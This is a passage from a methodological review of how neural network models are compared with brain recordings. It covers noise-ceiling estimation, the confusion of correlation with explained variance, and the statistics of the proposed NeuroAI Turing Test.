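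The real recordings support the formulas less directly, because nobody knows their true ceilings. As the number of recordings grew, the estimates rose and fell in much the same way as in the simulations. On the Sherlock data, leave-one-out prediction gave a higher ceiling than leave-one-out correlation in both regions. The gap might mean that people's brains mix the signals differently, but it could also appear without any individual differences, because combining many voxels averages out noise.

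The tests therefore give good reason to expect ceiling estimates to be biased downward when the responses come from different people, but they do not measure how large the bias is in real brains. Maier and colleagues point out that simulations with quite different true ceilings can produce the same estimates. For the average response of the Sherlock viewers, the true ceiling could be anywhere between the across-trial variance estimate and 1.

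### Scores above 100% of the ceiling

In the worked example with 16 people, leave-one-out correlation puts the ceiling at 0.68. A perfect model of each individual would correlate at 0.84 and so score 122% of that ceiling. A model that correlates at 0.75 would score 110% and seem to have explained everything, although it has reached only 90% of the true ceiling.

Chance can also push a score above 100%, even with repeats from one person. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) estimated ceilings from ten repeats of a test story and found that noise alone pushed the normalised score above 100% in some voxels. This is most likely where the ceiling is low. A correlation of 0.15 in a voxel with an estimated ceiling of 0.10 gives a score of 150%.

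*Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* deals with such voxels by never dividing by less than 0.3. The voxel above would then score 50%. The researchers chose 0.3 because it made the corrected scores closest to a normal distribution, which is convenient but unrelated to how much signal the voxels contain. A floor removes impossible values, but it doesn't show how close the model is to the real limit.

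Voxels with low ceilings can also affect which of two models scores higher. For example, one voxel might have a ceiling of 0.8 and another a ceiling of 0.1. If Model A correlates at 0.60 with the first and 0.05 with the second, and Model B at 0.50 and 0.08, Model A has the higher average correlation. But after each correlation is divided by its voxel's ceiling, Model A averages 63% and Model B averages 71%. The order reverses because Model B's correlation is 0.03 higher in the voxel that contains hardly any signal.

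When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval. It runs from the raw correlation, which would be the right score if the ceiling were 1, to the raw correlation divided by the lower bound, or to 1 if that quotient is larger than 1.

| Model's correlation with each person | Score with a ceiling of 0.68 | Recommended interval | Score with the true ceiling of 0.84 |
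|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 88% | 60–88% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 110% | 75–100% | 90% |

The intervals are wide, but they contain the correct score in both rows. They also show that the data do not settle whether the second model has room to improve. They do not include the uncertainty from a limited number of images or people, which researchers would have to add. They can also fail for voxels with very weak signals, where the estimated ceiling may be too high to serve as a lower bound.

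To narrow the interval, researchers can calculate several lower bounds for each site and use the highest. They should use separate data to choose it, because the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average.

### A lower ceiling for what brains share

The true ceilings above count everything reproducible in a person's recording as signal. When the aim is to test whether a model is brain-like, Maier and colleagues would count only what most people share (see the first section). In the worked example, this lowers the ceiling from 0.84 to 0.71.

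The simple estimators do not always give this lower ceiling. In the worked example, leave-one-out correlation approaches 0.71 because each site has the same shared signal in everyone. In the example with swapped sites, everyone has both signals, so the shared ceiling is 1, but the estimator still gives 0.71. Maier and colleagues therefore expect their main findings to hold for the shared ceiling too.

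A model that correlates at 0.75 with each person would score 106% of the shared ceiling. The part of its success that comes from features specific to each person is weak evidence about brains in general.

### Confusing correlation with variance

Van Bree and colleagues describe the mistake of reading split-half reliability (2r / (1 + r), before taking the square root) as a maximum correlation instead of a maximum share of variance. This mistake is possible even with perfect estimates.

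Suppose the reliability is 0.64 and a model correlates with the data at 0.56. The highest possible correlation is √0.64 = 0.80.

| Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 / 0.64 | 88% | None, because it divides a correlation by a share of variance |
| 0.56 / 0.80 | 70% | Share of the highest possible correlation |
| 0.56² / 0.64 | 49% | Share of the explainable variance |

The mistaken figure of 88% makes the model look nearly complete, when it still misses half of the explainable variance. The error grows as the data get noisier. With a reliability of 0.25, a perfect model would correlate at 0.50 and appear to score 200%, so omitting the square root can also produce scores above the ceiling.

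Descriptions of methods often leave the square root out of the split-half ceiling. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) defines this ceiling as 2r / (1 + r). *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the Spearman–Brown corrected correlation between two halves of the data. Both give the correct ceiling for a model scored by the share of variance it explains (R²), but one that is too low for a model scored by correlation.

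Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping both numbers in the same units. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Yaghoobzadeh and Daliri (2025) measure their ceiling as a correlation between people, and square it before calculating how much of the explainable variance a set of features accounts for.

### What TRIBE's 54% means

d'Ascoli and colleagues did include the square root. Each of the four participants had watched two of the films, *Hidden Figures* and *Life*, twice. The researchers correlated the responses from the two viewings, and used this correlation, r, to calculate a ceiling of √(2r / (1 + r)) for each brain area. On average, TRIBE's correlation divided by the ceiling was 0.54.

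They then write that the model "captures 54% of explainable variance on average", but 0.54 is a ratio of two correlations, so the share of variance is its square, about 29%. If the ±0.1 reported with the score is the standard deviation across brain areas, averaging the squares instead gives about 30%. Either way, the model leaves roughly 70% of the explainable variance unexplained, rather than the 46% their sentence implies.

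The formula √(2r / (1 + r)) gives the ceiling for the average of two viewings, but d'Ascoli and colleagues do not specify whether they averaged the viewings before they scored the model. If they scored it on single viewings, the ceiling should have been √r, which is lower. An average correlation of 0.31 and a normalised score of 0.54 imply a typical ceiling of roughly 0.57, almost the same as the ceiling for two repeats at the example voxel. The ceiling for a single response at that voxel was 0.45, which would raise the normalised score to about 0.69 and the explained variance to about 48%.

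So 29% is the right conversion of the published score, but the true share could be higher if the ceiling and the score came from different kinds of data. Confusing correlation with variance matters less for the paper's other claim, that TRIBE comes close to the ceiling in areas for hearing and language, because a ratio near 1 stays near 1 when squared. At a ratio of 0.9, for example, the model would still explain 81% of the explainable variance.

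## Comparing brain-to-brain with model-to-brain similarity

Two people's brains usually resemble each other less than the noise ceiling would allow, so Feather and colleagues propose judging models against the similarity between brains. They call this the NeuroAI Turing Test. A model passes if its internal activity is as similar to each brain as the brains are to each other, and if it also behaves like the people or animals it represents. The test sets a clear target, but its statistical rule for passing is too lenient when there are few individuals or the recordings are noisy.

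### The two sets of scores

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if nobody could tell its behaviour from a person's. Feather and colleagues apply the same idea to internal activity:

1. Choose a measure of similarity, such as the correlation between two RDMs or the accuracy with which one set of responses predicts another.
2. Apply it to every pair of individuals. These are the brain-to-brain scores.
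3. Apply it to the model and each individual. These are the model-to-brain scores.
4. Compare the two sets with a statistical test that assumes nothing about the shape of their distributions, such as a rank-sum test.

The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and a summary such as the mean or median does not show that the model is systematically less similar to brains than brains are to each other.

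Suppose four monkeys form six pairs, with similarities of 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.61, 0.63 and 0.66. A model's similarities to the four monkeys are 0.50, 0.54, 0.57 and 0.60. The model averages 0.55 and the monkey pairs average 0.59, but the difference is not significant (one-sided rank-sum test, p = 0.13). The definition does not specify how large a difference makes the model's similarity "systematically" lower, so it does not determine whether this model passes.

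### Correcting for noise

A model's activations usually contain no noise, which would give the model an unfair advantage over a second brain. Feather and colleagues therefore divide the raw similarity by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, much as White and Burge did for people's responses.

When researchers use regression to predict one animal's responses from a second animal's, they replace the reliability of the second animal's responses with the reliability of the predictions. They measure this by fitting the regression separately to two halves of the trials and correlating the two sets of predictions.

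One detail of the published correction favours models because it underestimates the similarity between brains. Suppose two animals have a true similarity of 0.50, and the two halves of each animal's trials correlate at 0.60. The raw similarity between half of one animal's trials and half of the other's is 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. Dividing by √(0.60 × 0.60) recovers the true 0.50. But Feather and colleagues first use the Spearman–Brown formula to raise each reliability to 0.75, the value for a full set of trials. The raw similarity still comes from half-sets, so the corrected similarity is only 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40.

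For a model without noise, only the animal's reliability matters. A model with the same true similarity of 0.50 has a raw similarity of 0.50 × √0.60 = 0.39 and a corrected similarity of 0.39 / √0.75 = 0.45. The model therefore appears closer to each animal than another animal does, even though the true similarities are equal. The bias is small when the recordings are very reliable.

Individual differences remain even after a perfect noise correction. With the variance shares from the first section, two brains would then correlate at 0.71, and a perfect model of what they share would correlate with each brain at 0.85. A model that only matches brain-to-brain similarity therefore still has room to improve.

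### Why the proposal includes behaviour

Feather and colleagues argue that a model of a whole organism must match the organism's behaviour. If a model and a person behave differently, either their internal representations differ or they turn those representations into behaviour differently. Matching behaviour is not enough, however, to show that a model works like a brain.

Outperforming people also counts against a model here, because it makes the model easy to tell apart from a person. Feather and colleagues conclude that no model of the whole brain passes yet. They do not require a model of a single brain area to match behaviour, since it may represent an intermediate stage well without producing the right final answer.

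### Results by brain area

Feather and colleagues collected published comparisons from several areas. The studies in the table date from 2021 to 2023, so the results do not show how current models perform.

| Recordings | Best models compared with similarity between individuals |
|---|---|
| Macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT), used in recognising objects | About 90% |
| Human fMRI during natural images | About 90% |
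| Mouse visual cortex | Nearly 90% |
| Rodent medial entorhinal cortex, used in navigation | Close |
| Primate dorsomedial frontal cortex | Far below |
| Human auditory fMRI, compared by RDMs | Clearly below |

The frontal recordings come from research on how people and monkeys predict what will happen next in a physical scene. Models' behaviour also differed more from people's on these prediction tasks than on still images.

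The main visual dataset is HvM, a set of macaque recordings from 2015. Feather and colleagues used it to test a network based on ResNet-18, with several versions of a linear mapping and responses from several moments after the image appeared. They concluded that models had "reasonably saturated" HvM and that the field should move to other datasets. The same models seemed to have more room to improve when measured against the usual noise ceiling.

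The images in such experiments are often simple, which is one reason to move on. In *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), monkeys saw 2,560 images, each with a single object pasted onto a random natural background, while researchers recorded from 168 sites in IT. Many models might respond similarly to such images. Feather and colleagues expect more complex experiments to rule out more models, an idea known as the contravariance principle. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) develops this idea and treats the NeuroAI Turing Test as a clear statement of the field's goal.

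A model that scores 90% is still somewhat less similar to a brain than another brain is. Whether the test detects this difference depends on the number of individuals, so the score alone does not establish that the model passes.

### What a pass means with two or three animals

Studies of monkeys often record from only two or three animals. Even if every model-to-brain score is lower than every brain-to-brain score, the difference may not be significant in a rank test with so few scores.

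With three animals and a measure that gives the same result in both directions, there are three brain-to-brain scores and three model-to-brain scores. If the model and the brains do not differ, the six scores can fall into 20 equally likely arrangements. Only one of these puts all three model scores at the bottom, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Under the rule, a difference is significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, so no model could fail this part of the test, however low its scores.

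Regression can give a different score when it predicts animal A from animal B than when it predicts B from A. Each pair of animals then provides two scores, which makes smaller p-values possible.

| Animals | Smallest one-sided p, one score per pair | Smallest one-sided p, two scores per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/20 | 1/84 |
| 4 | 1/210 | 1/1,820 |

With two animals, the test cannot reject at the 5% level either way. Feather and colleagues do not state how many monkeys contributed to HvM, and that number determines whether a model could have failed on it.

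The p-values in the table also assume that the scores are independent, which they are not. With three animals, each animal belongs to two of the three pairs, so one poor recording lowers most of the brain-to-brain scores. Predicting A from B and B from A uses the same two recordings, so counting both adds less information than the second column suggests. Larger groups have the same problem, since eight people form 28 pairs but all 28 scores come from only eight people's data.

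Researchers could reduce this problem by making one comparison per animal. They would calculate each animal's average similarity to the other animals and subtract the model's similarity to that animal. This resembles ranking a model among the ten observers of the silhouettes, and it gives each animal equal weight. The differences are still not fully independent, because each animal also contributes to the others' averages.

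### What an equivalence test would require

Failing to find a difference does not show that two things are about equal, because small or noisy experiments often miss real differences. Under the proposed rule, collecting less data therefore makes a model more likely to pass.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before looking at the scores, researchers choose the largest shortfall they would accept, called the margin. The model passes only if the data rule out a larger shortfall.

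Suppose the margin is 0.05, and a model's similarity to each animal is on average 0.02 lower than the other animals' average similarity to that animal. The shortfalls have a standard deviation of 0.08 across animals. The table gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the mean shortfall, assuming the shortfalls are independent.

| Animals | Average shortfall | Largest plausible shortfall | Significant difference? | Within the margin of 0.05? |
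|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.155 | No | Not shown |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.074 | No | Not shown |
| 32 | 0.02 | 0.044 | No | Yes |

An ordinary test finds no significant difference in any row, but only the experiment with 32 animals shows that the model is close enough. To also reject models that are more similar to brains than brains are to each other, researchers need to check that the difference is within the margin in both directions.

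Choosing the margin is the hard part. If the average similarity between animals is 0.60, a model at 90% of that value falls short by 0.06. It would fail with a margin of 0.05 and could pass with a margin of 0.10. Researchers could base the margin on how much individual animals differ in their similarity to the others, as long as they fix it in advance.

### A claimed pass in mouse touch

In *Task-Optimized Convolutional Recurrent Networks Align with Tactile Processing in the Rodent Brain*, Chung, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the proposal to the part of the mouse brain that processes touch from the whiskers. They trained networks to recognise objects from simulated whisker contacts, then compared 62 models with recordings from 11 mice. The best models scored above the average similarity between mice, and Chung and colleagues described this as "robustly passing" the NeuroAI Turing Test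 on the dataset.

The data are too noisy to support such a strong conclusion. The mice touched a concave and a convex object at three distances each. These six conditions give an RDM of only 15 pairs, so each correlation between RDMs is very uncertain. When Chung and colleagues compared each mouse with the pooled neurons of the others, the average similarity was 0.175 with a standard error of 0.161. An interval of two standard errors on either side runs from about −0.15 to 0.50. Because it includes zero, the data do not establish that the mice resembled one another on this measure.

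Noise also pushed some corrected scores above 1, and the highest similarity between two mice was 1.16. The models had a further advantage because Chung and colleagues chose each model's best layer using the same data they used to score it.

Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the small range of stimuli may explain the low average similarity between mice. The models' high scores are still some evidence that they capture structure in these recordings, but such an uncertain average is a weak baseline for judging the models.

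### Feather and colleagues' replies to objections

An obvious objection is that poor data make the test too easy. Feather and colleagues agree that the measured similarity between individuals is a lower bound on the true value, but they see this as a fault of the datasets, not the test. They recommend checking how the similarity grows with more neurons, stimuli or repeats. In mouse visual cortex, extrapolations suggested that the similarity would approach 1 with more recorded neurons.

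That result makes a pass on today's data less likely to hold. A larger sample of one animal's neurons can predict another animal's neurons better, but all of a model's activations are already available. Recording more neurons could therefore raise the pass mark while leaving the model's score about the same. Feather and colleagues accept that a pass is provisional and want repeated tests on new data, like further rounds of questions in Turing's original test. An equivalence test would help because a model could not pass it when the data are inadequate.

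They also consider the opposite worry, that no model could pass. They point to progress on the visual and entorhinal cortex, and see areas where models fall far short as useful places to look for better models.

Another objection comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Feather and colleagues reply that the proposal doesn't depend on any single measure, because each similarity measure gives a different NeuroAI Turing Test and researchers should use several. They add that scores on existing measures have often levelled off or fallen as models changed, which would be surprising if the measures were easy to exploit.

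This flexibility makes it harder to optimise a model for one score, but it also makes it easier for researchers to choose a favourable score afterwards. For example, a model might match brains on RDMs but fail on individual neurons. Saying that a model "passes the NeuroAI Turing Test" therefore means little without naming the measure, dataset and brain area, and researchers should choose all three before they see the results.

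The same reply applies to people who define a brain-like model by a principle, such as saving energy or predicting the next input. Feather and colleagues say that researchers can build their preferred principle into the measure and then compare individuals with each other to see how close a model needs to come.

Feather and colleagues also recognise that a model can exceed brain-to-brain similarity by resembling an average brain. They suggest a stricter test for models claimed to explain variation, in which several versions of the model, perhaps trained from different random starting points, should differ from one another about as much as animals do.

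### Using the mappings that work between animals

If each measure gives a different test, researchers need a reason to prefer one. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose using the strictest kind of mapping that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. Matching neurons one to one is too strict, because even healthy brains differ in their number of neurons. A very flexible mapping can make different brain areas look alike.

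One study tested several kinds of mapping on recordings from 31 mice that saw 118 stimuli, and on human fMRI responses to about 1,000 photographs. Matching individual units predicted responses in other individuals poorly in both datasets. In mice, the best method combined a linear mapping with a correction for the way neurons turn their input into firing. In people, regularised linear regression did best. These methods also distinguished between brain areas better than the stricter unit matching did, so a stricter mapping was not automatically a better test.

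Thobani and colleagues also require the mapping to work in both directions, because either of two brains can predict the other. If half of a model's features match those in a brain and the other half are unrelated to it, the model could predict the brain perfectly from the matching half, but the brain could predict only that half of the model's features.

In the human data, predicting brain responses from models barely separated several networks that earlier work had ranked differently, but predicting the models from brain responses separated them strongly. It favoured networks trained to arrange their units in space somewhat as the visual cortex does. Thobani and colleagues note that incomplete recordings may affect predictions from brain to model. A model's feature can look irrelevant because the researchers did not record the neurons that share it. Comparing these predictions with predictions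 between two equally incomplete brain recordings would partly address this problem.

*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) reports a score that combines both directions. If F is the share of variance explained in the brain and R the share explained in the model, the score is 2FR / (F + R). A model with F = 50% and R = 10% scores 17%, compared with an ordinary average of 30%.

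### When equal scores hide different matches

A model that predicts a brain's response as well as another brain does may still predict different parts of that response than the other brain does. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* gives the example of a language model that tracks letters but can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which tracks sounds, because longer written words usually contain more sounds.

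In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) developed a way to look for such differences. They used fMRI recordings from eight people who each saw the same 515 photographs several times. For each person, they identified patterns of visual cortex activity that they could reliably predict from other repeats of the same images. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully predictions from another person's brain or from a model contained each pattern. Predictions from other people's brains averaged 0.96 on the most reliable pattern and 0.87 across the top ten, weighted toward the more reliable ones.

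The researchers compared trained networks with untrained copies that predicted brain responses almost equally well. As a baseline, they measured the difference in recovered patterns within pairs of human brains that had nearly equal accuracy, and set a threshold that 90% of those pairs stayed below. Of the 29 pairs of trained and untrained networks, 23 exceeded the threshold, and the trained network recovered more in 21 of those.

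These results cover only the early and intermediate visual areas, and the patterns have no known meaning yet. But the results show why matching the average similarity between brains is not enough. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) raises a similar problem across areas. According to Nakamura and colleagues' summary, models with similar scores in each area can still differ in whether they reproduce the relationships between areas. Feather and colleagues' proposal can accommodate both findings, because researchers can compare the model with other brains again, using the recovered patterns or the relationships between areas as the measure.
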